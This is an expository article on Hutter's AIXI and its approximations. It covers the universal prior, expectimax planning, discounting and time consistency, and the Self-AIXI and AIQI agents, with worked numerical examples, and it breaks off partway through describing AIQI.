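# AIXI and its computable approximations: what an ideal Bayesian reinforcement learner would do, and whether it plans

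## How AIXI is defined

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to collect reward in an environment it does not know beforehand. Marcus Hutter, then at the IDSIA research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, proposed it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000) by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best course of action for an agent that knows how probable each response of its environment is, as a backgammon player knows the odds of the dice. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction covers a predictor that does not know the probabilities and whose forecasts do not affect what happens next, as with the weather. Hutter's combination covers an agent that must act without knowing the probabilities. The name is "AI" followed by the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for Solomonoff's distribution, and the earliest papers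 write it AIξ.

AIXI is meant to define the problem of artificial intelligence. No program can compute it exactly, so nobody can build it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has precisely specified the driving problem. He offered AIXI as one way to specify all such problems at once.

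Hutter gave the first full account of AIXI in a 2000 technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. The current textbook is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, Quarel and Catt. They call it both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book because it teaches the prerequisites more gently and adds twenty years of later work, including programs that approximate AIXI.

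### Actions, percepts and histories

At each time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as computers that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent learns about the environment only through percepts.

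Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a robot as an example. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network, and its observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

The history at step $t$, written $h_{<t}$, is the full record $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. Much research on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future, which is nearly true of the board position in chess. AIXI's definition does not assume this, so the agent uses the entire history, and no shorter summary is sufficient in general. Because each history is longer than the one before, no situation ever repeats, and the agent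 can never look up what worked the last time it was in exactly the same state.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every possible history, an action or a probability for each action. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. Percepts may depend on past actions but not on future ones. By convention, $\mu$ stands for the true environment and $\nu$ for any candidate environment.

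The agent and the environment influence each other only through the shared tapes. This separation fits a chess program well but a robot less well, because the robot's computer is a physical object that its surroundings can damage or alter. The standard treatment also assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1. Together with a suitable rule for weighting future rewards, these assumptions guarantee that a best policy exists.

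### Value and horizon

The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its future rewards, not just the next one. Hutter illustrates the difference with a series of chess games in which the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. An agent that looked only one move ahead would see no reward and would play very badly. Also rewarding it for captured pieces would hardly help.

The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount weight $\gamma_k$ that fixes how much a reward at step $k$ counts:

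$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight of all steps from $t$ onwards. Dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without discounting or a cut-off, the sum could be infinite, which would make comparing policies meaningless.

The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts rewards, and it can be set in several ways. A fixed lifetime $m$ gives equal weight to every step up to $m$ and none afterwards. A moving window counts the next $h$ rewards at every step, but the agent may abandon a plan it made one step earlier because the window now includes a further reward. Geometric discounting multiplies the weight by a constant at each step, so the horizon is in effect also a constant length. With a factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps always hold 99 per cent of the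 remaining weight. If the weight of step $k$ falls as $1/k^2$, the horizon grows with age, and an agent at step $t$ places about half of its remaining weight on the next $t$ steps. Hutter saw some appeal in this last option because people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. He also called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

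### The agent that knows its environment

Suppose first that the agent knows $\mu$. Finding the best action is then a matter of working backwards from the end of its lifetime. At the last step the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. At the step before, each action has an expected reward plus the expected value of acting well afterwards, and so on back to the present. With a fixed lifetime and undiscounted rewards,

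$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) = \max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\left(r_k + V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<k}a_ke_k)\right)\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

where the value after step $m$ is zero. Computer scientists call this calculation expectimax, because it alternates between taking an expectation over percepts and taking a maximum over actions. Hutter's name for the resulting agent is AIμ.

AIμ is optimal by definition, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward in $\mu$. If $\mu$ is computable and the lifetime is finite, a program could in principle carry out the whole calculation, given enough time. Hutter considered this part of the theory unremarkable because it depends entirely on the unrealistic assumption that the agent knows its environment. AIXI drops that assumption and replaces $\mu$ with something else.

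### The universal prior and the mixture

The substitute is Solomonoff's universal prior. It is defined using a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, with the bits of the program chosen by coin flips. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior probability of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$, which is the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all programs whose output begins with $x$. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024, and each additional bit halves the contribution.

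The formula combines two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that agrees with the evidence, and the sum includes them all. Ockham's razor favours simple explanations, and the sum gives short programs most of the weight. Simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program for an object. Program length depends on the programming language, so the prior depends on the choice of $U$.

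The case for such a prior is that predictions based on it become accurate on any data that a computable process generates. For any computable distribution $\rho$, the universal prior assigns every string at least $2^{-K(\rho)}$ times the probability that $\rho$ assigns it, up to a constant factor. This limits how much worse its predictions can be, in total, than those of the true distribution. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* includes a bound for the simplest case, in which a program of length $\ell$ generates an infinite sequence. A predictor that always predicts the symbol with the highest universal probability makes at most about $1.4\,\ell$ mistakes. For a 100-bit program, that is at most about 140 mistakes over the whole sequence.

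To use the prior for an agent, Hutter let the programs read actions. A program $q$ now stands for an environment: it takes in the actions so far and prints percepts. The mixture $\xi$ gives a sequence of percepts, in response to a sequence of actions, the total weight of the programs that would print it:

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t \parallel a_1\ldots a_t) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_t)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_t} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

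One can also write $\xi$ as a weighted average of probabilistic environments $\nu$, each with a starting weight $w(\nu)$ of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Either way, the result is a single predictive environment, and the only assumption about the true environment is that it is computable.

The mixture learns by Bayes' rule. After a history, the weight of $\nu$ becomes

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \parallel a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \parallel a_{<t})}$$

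so an environment gains weight when it gave the percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one. For a deterministic program the rule is harsher. One wrong percept eliminates it, and the survivors keep their relative weights. Only percepts count as evidence. The agent's own actions enter as conditions and by themselves speak for no hypothesis.

### Why the probabilities do not add up to one

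In an ordinary probability distribution, the probability of a string $x$ equals the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations, $x0$ and $x1$. Under the universal prior, the continuations add up to less than $x$, because some programs print $x$ and then halt, or run forever without printing anything more. These programs add to the weight of $x$ but not to the weight of either continuation. Mathematicians call an assignment that can fall short in this way a semimeasure.

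Excluding the programs that stall would fix this, but no algorithm can determine which programs those are, so the theory has to include them all (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). Solomonoff rescaled the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, but a program can no longer approximate the rescaled probabilities from below by running more and more programs and adding up their contributions.

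The missing probability affects how the agent values its actions. The usual value formula counts nothing for steps that never happen, so a hypothesis whose percepts stop has the same effect as one in which the reward is zero forever after. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's belief in its own death. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1, while always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3. The agent therefore prefers action 1, as though it were avoiding death.

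Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with real danger. They propose that one may just as well read it as ignorance, in which case it could belong to any continuation. The standard value function is a special case of this reading too. The two readings differ when the agent maximises something other than a sum of non-negative rewards.

### The AIXI equation

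AIXI is the agent that results from putting $\xi$ where AIμ has $\mu$. With a fixed lifetime $m$, its action at step $t$ is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. One possible future is a particular sequence of actions and percepts from now until step $m$, which follows the actual history. For each such future, the sum over $q$ adds the weights of all programs that print exactly these percepts, past and future, in response to exactly these actions. Programs that don't reproduce the past percepts are excluded, so AIXI learns through this sum and needs no separate learning step. Bayes' rule would also divide by the total weight of the programs that match the past, but that number is the same for every action, so leaving it out doesn't change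 which action AIXI chooses.

The sum $r_t+\cdots+r_m$ is the total reward in the fixed future. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them. Multiplying this total by the weight and summing over the possible percepts gives an expected reward, up to the missing constant.

The alternating maxima and sums are expectimax again. The last pair selects the best final action given everything before it, and the pair to its left does the same one step earlier. Because the maximum over $a_{t+1}$ is to the right of the sum over $e_t$, the choice of $a_{t+1}$ can depend on $e_t$. The formula therefore evaluates a whole plan with a branch for each possible percept, rather than a single sequence of actions. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action rather than its value. The agent takes this one action, receives a real percept, and applies the same formula to a history one step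 longer.

Recent papers usually define AIXI in one sentence. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, defines it as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. There can be several optimal policies, because two actions may tie for the highest value, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes. Any rule for breaking ties will work.

AIXI and AIμ differ in a single factor of the formula, but only AIXI can gain by learning which environment it is in, because AIμ is given the true one. Percepts change the weights AIXI assigns to programs, and better weights lead to better actions later, so an experiment can be worth the reward it gives up. The formula contains no separate bonus for curiosity, and any exploration AIXI does comes from the calculation of expected reward.

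### An example with two levers

Suppose the agent has $m$ pulls on two levers. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The risky lever also gives the same reward every time, but the agent considers two hypotheses about what that reward is. It is 0 under hypothesis A, a program of 10 bits, and 1 under hypothesis B, a program of 11 bits. AIXI itself would weigh infinitely many other programs, but two are enough to show the mechanism. The starting weights are $2^{-10}$ for A and $2^{-11}$ for B, which normalize to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

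Pulling the safe lever teaches the agent nothing, since both hypotheses predict the same 0.5. One pull of the risky lever settles everything. If it pays 1, program A drops out, and the agent stays with the risky lever for a total of $m$. If it pays 0, program B drops out, and the agent goes back to the safe lever for the remaining $m-1$ pulls, which pay $(m-1)/2$. The expected total is

$$\frac{1}{3}\,m+\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{m-1}{2}=\frac{2m-1}{3}$$

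against $m/2$ for staying safe throughout. The first is larger exactly when $m$ exceeds 2. The last column of the table gives the average that an agent would earn if someone told it at the outset which hypothesis was true.

| Pulls | Risky lever first | Safe throughout | Told the truth at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
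| 10 | 6.33 | 5.00 | 6.67 |

With a single pull the agent takes the safe lever. With two it is indifferent, and with three or more it tries the risky lever immediately, although it assigns a probability of 2/3 to that pull paying nothing. Each safe pull beforehand would lower the expected total by 1/6, because it would leave fewer pulls in which to benefit if the risky lever turned out to be better. With two or more pulls, not knowing whether A is true lowers the agent's total by 1/3 of a point on average, because in the two cases out of three where A is true, it gives up one safe payment of 0.5.

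If B is $d$ bits longer than A, the experiment raises expected total reward only when $m$ exceeds $2^d$. If the difference is 10 bits, the agent would need more than 1,024 pulls ahead of it to justify giving up half a point to try the risky lever once.

The example also shows why the order of the operators matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) puts the sum over environments before the maxima over all later actions. Taken literally, this defines a different agent, one that chooses the best later actions for each hypothesis separately, as if it would learn the truth after the first step whatever it did. With the levers, a safe first pull would be worth $1/2+2(m-1)/3$ and a risky one $1/3+2(m-1)/3$. The safe lever would have the higher value at every step, for every $m$, so the agent would never experiment. In Hutter's version the sum over programs is innermost, so the agent must follow one plan for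 all the hypotheses until the percepts distinguish them.

### What "Bayes-optimal" promises

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected value under AIXI's own mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments under the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. This mostly restates AIXI's definition. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter compared it with the accepted Bayesian treatment of slot-machine problems, where one assumes a prior over the unknown odds, maximises the expected winnings and regards the solution as optimal by construction. Anyone who accepts the prior therefore has to accept the policy, but Bayes-optimality gives no guarantee to someone who doubts it.

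Bayes-optimality does not guarantee success in the true environment. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, refer to a case he calls Heaven and Hell. There are two actions and two possible environments. The agent's first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, and which action leads to which reward depends on the environment. An agent that knows its environment can choose the action that leads to 1. Any other agent has to guess, and each guess is wrong in one of the environments. Learning afterwards doesn't help, because the first choice can't be undone. This problem is not specific to AIXI, since no policy does well in both environments.

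Bayes-optimality also does not guarantee that the agent will discover what it has missed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in any environment the mixture includes, the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The proof does not extend to policies the agent does not follow. If the lever agent has a moving window of one pull, it will choose the safe lever forever, since 1/2 is more than 1/3, and it will predict its payment correctly every time. If hypothesis B is true, it will forgo half a point at every pull without ever seeing evidence against its beliefs.

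A stronger property is asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent eventually acts as well as one that knew the true environment from the start. Hutter wrote in 2000 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but presented this as a claim that still needed support. Heaven and Hell rules out asymptotic optimality for some sets of environments. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) summarises later results as showing that AIXI itself explores too little to be asymptotically optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that under some universal priors, AIXI's behaviour never converges to optimal behaviour.

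## The view that AIXI plans at every step

The strongest case for calling AIXI a planner is that planning is part of its definition. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) divides the AIXI equation into "planning", which is the expectimax search into the future, and "learning", which is the use of the mixture to predict percepts. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) considered how AIXI would come to have each of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. He thought AIXI would have to acquire logical reasoning, which is not built in, because it helps to collect reward. He expected AIXI to become creative too, but nobody had proved that it would. He considered planning to be built in, because the equation's alternating maxima and sums already perform it. They search through all the possible futures of AIXI's entire life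 before each action.

### One plan, two formulas

A plan in this sense is a policy, which fixes an action for every sequence of percepts that might arrive along the way. Such plans are large even in tiny problems. With two actions, two possible percepts and three steps to go, a plan specifies one action for now, one for each of the two percepts that may follow, and one for each of the four pairs of percepts after that. That makes seven choices and 128 possible plans. With five steps to go, there are 31 choices and more than two billion plans.

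Hutter gave AIXI in two forms. In one of them, the agent compares whole plans and chooses the best outright:

$$\pi^*_t := \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_{t-1})\,=\,e_1\ldots e_{t-1}}2^{-\ell(q)}\,R_{t:m}(\pi,q)$$

Here $R_{t:m}(\pi,q)$ is the total reward from step $t$ to step $m$ when policy $\pi$ interacts with program $q$. The sum covers every program that reproduces the percepts so far. The agent then takes the action that $\pi^*_t$ gives for the current history. The other form is the AIXI equation with its nested maxima, which has no explicit policy term.

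Hutter proved that the two forms produce the same actions. The reason is that a plan may choose separately after each percept, so the best plan consists of the best continuation after each one. If $g(e,a)$ is the contribution to expected reward from percept $e$ followed by action $a$, and $f$ is a rule that assigns an action to each percept, then

$$\max_{f}\sum_{e} g(e,f(e)) = \sum_{e}\max_{a} g(e,a)$$

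Applying this at each step turns a single choice among plans into alternating maxima and sums. In the five-step problem, this nested form requires examining 1,024 possible futures instead of two billion plans, though the number of futures still grows exponentially with the horizon.

The equivalence supports the word "planning", even if the inner maxima are seen only as a way to assign a value to the present action. An agent that evaluates them also finds the best action for every later situation it might reach within the horizon, and the present action is best only assuming that those later actions follow. Other agents may behave similarly without searching so deeply, but AIXI's definition refers to the whole plan.

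### How the plan includes learning

AIXI's plan also accounts for what the agent will have learned by the time it reaches each branch. Veness and colleagues point out that a mixture of environments is itself an environment, so the same search works whether or not the agent knows the true one. But the search must update the probabilities as it moves into the hypothetical future, because the agent would know more by then.

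The earlier two-lever example shows why this matters. With three pulls left, trying the risky lever first gave an average total reward of 1.67, compared with 1.5 for three safe pulls, because the agent could stay with the risky lever if it gave a reward and go back to the safe one if it did not.

Suppose that the search never updated the probability of 1/3 that the risky lever pays. After the first risky pull, another would appear to be worth 1/3 whatever the result, so the plan would continue with two safe pulls. This plan would be worth 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33, and the agent would never experiment. The difference between 1.67 and 1.33 is the value of being able to react to the result.

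### Taking one action and planning again

AIXI carries out only the first action of its plan before it calculates again. Its plan already has a branch for every possible percept, so AIXI cannot be replanning because something happened that the plan did not allow for, as a robot might.

Hutter showed that an agent with a fixed lifetime follows the same policy whether it makes a new plan at every step and takes only that plan's first action, or chooses a whole policy at the start, provided that it breaks ties in the same way. Such an agent could do all its planning before its first action and afterwards look up what to do.

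With a moving window, however, the agent can abandon its earlier plan. The version of AIXI that Veness and colleagues define has such a window, because it always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Whether AIXI follows its own plans therefore depends on how it weights future rewards.

### When the agent keeps to its plans

An agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the action it plans for a later history is the action it will choose if that history occurs. People are often not time-consistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of someone who prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but who after 30 days would rather have \$100 today than \$110 tomorrow.

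To find out which agents pass, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different set of weights at each step. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent gives, at step $k$, to a reward at step $t$. They proved that the agent is time-consistent exactly when

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

for some positive number $\alpha_k$ at each step $k$. The agent may multiply all its remaining weights by the same number, which does not affect its choices, but it may not change their proportions.

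A change in the proportions can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an agent now weights two future dates 1 to 0.9, but will later weight them 1 to 0.7. It can have a reward of 0.8 on the earlier date or 1 on the later date. It now plans to wait, since 0.9 is more than 0.8. When the earlier date arrives, it will take the 0.8, because waiting is then worth only 0.7. For any change in the proportions, some pair of rewards produces such a reversal.

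| Weighting | Weight at step $k$ of a reward at step $t$ | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime $m$ | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | Yes |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1 | Yes |
| Power | $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1 | Yes |
| Moving window of $h$ steps | 1 for the next $h$ rewards, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, with $\kappa$ above 0 | No |

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent choice if a reward's weight depends only on how long the agent must wait for it. Power discounting is also consistent because its weights depend on the date of the reward, counted from the beginning of the agent's life. Recent theory mostly rules out inconsistency by definition. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, the reward at step $k$ has weight $\gamma_k$ whatever the current step.

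### A prize that grows with waiting

Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) contains a simple case in which the choice of weights determines what the agent does. The only reward is a prize that the agent may take once, at any step. At step $k$ the prize is worth $1-1/k$, so it is worth nothing at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.67 at step 3, and ever closer to 1 after that. The agent knows all this, so it has nothing to learn.

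The first example is an agent with a moving window of five steps. At step 1 its window ends at step 5, where the prize is worth 0.8, and it plans to take the prize then. At step 2 the window reaches step 6, where the prize is worth 0.83, so it plans to wait until step 6. At every later step $k$ it plans to take the prize at step $k+4$, so it never takes the prize and its total reward is zero.

The next agent discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. From step 1, taking the prize at step 3 is worth 0.81 × 0.67 = 0.540, at step 4 it is worth 0.729 × 0.75 = 0.547, and at step 5 it is worth 0.656 × 0.80 = 0.525. The agent therefore plans to take the prize at step 4. At step 4, taking the prize immediately is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth only 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the agent takes the prize as planned.

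| Current step | Five-step window: planned step | Value it expects | Discount of 0.9: planned step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.86 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.88 | 4 (takes it) |
| 100 | 104 | 0.99 | – |

With a discount factor $\gamma$, waiting one more step after step $k$ increases the discounted reward only while $k^2 < 1/(1-\gamma)$. A much more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.999$, would still take the prize, but not until step 32.

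The window causes trouble because its far edge moves, bringing in a reward that previously had no weight. A growing horizon does not by itself cause this. An agent that weights step $t$ by $1/t^2$ looks further ahead as it gets older, yet it plans to take the prize at step 2 and does so. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* notes that a horizon reaching to step $k^2$ can also lead to very poor performance. In the prize example, the edge of that horizon would move away even faster.

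The example shows that an agent can have a plan and never carry it out. At step 1, the window agent performs the same calculation as an agent with a fixed lifetime of five steps. Both make the same plan, expect a reward of 0.8 and start by waiting. The fixed-lifetime agent collects the 0.8 at step 5, but the window agent never collects anything.

AIXI does not store its plan or compare later actions with it. A time-consistent AIXI carries out its plan because each new calculation produces the rest of the same plan. AIXI therefore plans at every step whatever its horizon, but it pursues a plan over time only with some horizons.

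### Postponement in an experiment

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues observed the same kind of postponement in a running program. Their agent knew its environment and approximated expectimax by sampling possible futures. One action earned 4 points immediately, while the other earned 1,000 but only after the agent had chosen it six times in a row. At each step, the researchers read the agent's current plan from its search tree, then checked whether its next action matched that plan.

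With geometric discounting they counted no departures at any discount factor they tried. With hyperbolic discounting, at one setting of $\kappa$, they counted 200 departures in a run of 200 steps. Each time, the agent planned to take the 4 points once and then begin the six steps towards the 1,000. Each new plan also put the small reward first, so the agent never began those six steps. It earned 792 points in total, whereas an agent that always went for the large reward earned 33,000. Departures appeared only at this setting, so an inconsistent discount can cause this behaviour but usually doesn't. At the other settings, the agent's preference between the two rewards was strong enough that the change in weights did not reverse it.

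### Could the agent allow for its own changes of mind?

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This fits the window agent well. Its beliefs about the prize are correct, but it computes the inner maxima as if, at step 5, it will still disregard everything after step 5.

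Lattimore and Hutter examined what an agent should do if it knows how its weights will change. They proposed treating the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and looking for a policy under which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. They proved that such a policy always exists under their assumptions. For the five-step window, one solution is to take the prize at step 5 or, failing that, at step 10, 15 and so on. At step 5, the next step at which the policy would take the prize is step 10, which lies outside the window, so waiting appears to be worth nothing and the agent takes the prize of 0.8.

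This repairs the example, but the resulting agent is no longer AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter showed that such a policy can differ from the result of any expectimax calculation, whatever the discount. There may also be several solutions with different rewards, and the method does not determine which one the players should adopt. They regard this as another reason to use time-consistent weights from the start.

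However, time consistency does not guarantee that a good plan exists. If the agent lives forever and gives every step equal weight, its weights never change, but there is no best time to take the prize because the next step is always better. Hutter gave a similar example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row can then take $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The initial period of work grows with the lifetime, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing. Discounts whose weights have a finite sum avoid this problem.

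Any program that searches to a fixed depth has a moving window, so these results are also relevant to practical agents. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the loss from inconsistency, judged by the agent's original weights, is small if the weights change little in total from step to step. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cause little loss, and so does cutting off the distant future if the search is deep enough for the omitted weights to be tiny. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs routinely search to a fixed depth and seldom seem to perform worse as a result, presumably because few games offer a prize that keeps growing while the player waits.

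## The view that AIXI is a standard of choice, not a planner

The AIXI equation assigns an action to every history, and according to the rival view it does nothing more. AIXI is then a function rather than a process. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 91" describes the number 13, which anyone can find by trial division, by a faster method or in a printed table. The word "largest" does not imply that a search takes place. Similarly, the maxima in the equation define the best action without specifying how to find it. Expectimax is one way to find it, and on this view the word "planning" describes expectimax rather than AIXI.

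Hutter's proof that his two formulas for AIXI agree supports this view. One formula compares whole plans, while the other alternates maxima and sums. If AIXI were a procedure, it could hardly be both. No program can carry out either calculation exactly, so there is no actual search that "planning" could describe.

A machine could in principle make AIXI's choices for a fixed lifetime by looking them up in a table, though one can object that somebody had to plan to fill in the table. A better test would be an agent that reaches AIXI's standard of performance without searching at any stage, and researchers have defined two agents that come close.

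### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its future actions instead of optimising them. It keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a second mixture, $\zeta$ (zeta), over policies. Each candidate policy $\pi$ has a starting weight $\omega(\pi)$, and the agent's own actions are the evidence:

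$$\omega(\pi \mid h_{1:t}) = \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

A policy gains weight when it gave the agent's latest action a higher probability than $\zeta$ did. Self-AIXI, unlike AIXI, therefore learns about its own policy from its actions.

Write $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ for the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and then following policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The two agents differ in one symbol:

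$$\text{AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\xi}(h,a) \qquad\qquad \text{Self-AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

AIXI values each action on the assumption that its later actions will be optimal, whereas Self-AIXI assumes that they will follow its self-model, $\zeta$. At each step, Self-AIXI computes the value of every action, takes the best one, receives a percept, and updates both $\zeta$ and its mixture over environments. The chosen action is at least as good as the average of the actions that $\zeta$ predicted, so the agent tends to do slightly better than it would by following $\zeta$. Updating $\zeta$ on the better action then raises the baseline that the next choice improves on.

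How well this works depends on the self-model. In the two-lever example, with three pulls left and a probability of 1/3 that the risky lever pays, AIXI tries the risky lever because its expected total is 1.67, against 1.5 for the safe one. If Self-AIXI expects to pull levers at random after this pull, it values the risky lever at 1.17 and the safe one at 1.33. It chooses the safe one because it doesn't expect to use what it would learn from the risky one. If it expects to act as AIXI would after this pull, the values are 1.67 and 1.5, and it chooses the risky lever, as AIXI does.

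A poor self-model can also persist. Suppose the agent lives forever with a discount factor of 0.9, and its starting weights strongly favour the policy "pull the safe lever whatever happens". On the normalised scale, a risky pull is worth about 0.48 and a safe pull 0.50, so the agent keeps pulling the safe lever, as it predicted. It also predicts that it would pull the safe lever after a risky pull that paid 1. This is wrong, because it would then stay with the risky lever. But the agent never pulls the risky lever, so no evidence corrects the mistake.

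Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's value under $\xi$ converges in expectation to AIXI's in every environment in the mixture. Their proof assumes geometric discounting and a class of candidate policies that contains Self-AIXI's own. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning that the value it would forgo after the worst next action is less than $1/\gamma$ times the value it forgoes on its actual path. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first value must be less than about 11 per cent larger than the second. In the lever case, the predicted behaviour forgoes about 0.167 after a risky pull and 0.133 after a safe one. The first is 25 per cent larger, so the condition fails. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for Self-AIXI outside some exotic classes of environments, but the lever case, which needs only two levers and an unlucky prior, is not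 very exotic.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee call the assumptions unjustified, following a criticism by Cole Wyeth. To fix this, they have Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at every step. Every branch then occurs occasionally, which gives the self-model the evidence it lacked. They prove, without the off-policy condition, that this agent eventually comes within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. The margin cannot shrink to zero while $\tau$ stays fixed, because random actions reduce reward.

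Catt and colleagues also compared the program of Veness and colleagues, which approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures, with a modified version. The original program predicts percepts by context tree weighting, which averages many models of how the next bit depends on recent ones. It fills in the later actions of each sampled future at random, whereas the modified version uses its self-model. Each program played each game once for 10,000 steps, with 500 samples per step. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps.

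| Game | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction clearly helped in the last three games and made no significant difference in the first two. Both programs search, so the experiment is evidence that a self-model makes search more efficient, but it does not show whether a self-model can replace search.

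### AIQI: predicting only the reward

Kim and Lee go further with their own agent, AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"), which has no model of the environment at all. Its mixtures contain rules for predicting a single number, the reward that will follow an action. That number is the return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}$$

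With $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 3$ and $M = 10$, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.181, which rounds down to 0.1.

There is a complication, because returns arrive late. At step 10 the agent does not yet know the three-step return from step 9, which depends on rewards at steps 10 and 11. AIQI therefore writes returns into its history only at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N = 3$, the record it uses at step 10 contains the returns from steps 1, 4 and 7, all of which it can calculate by then. It keeps $N$ such records, each with its own mixture of predictors, and uses them in rotation. Each step then runs as follows:

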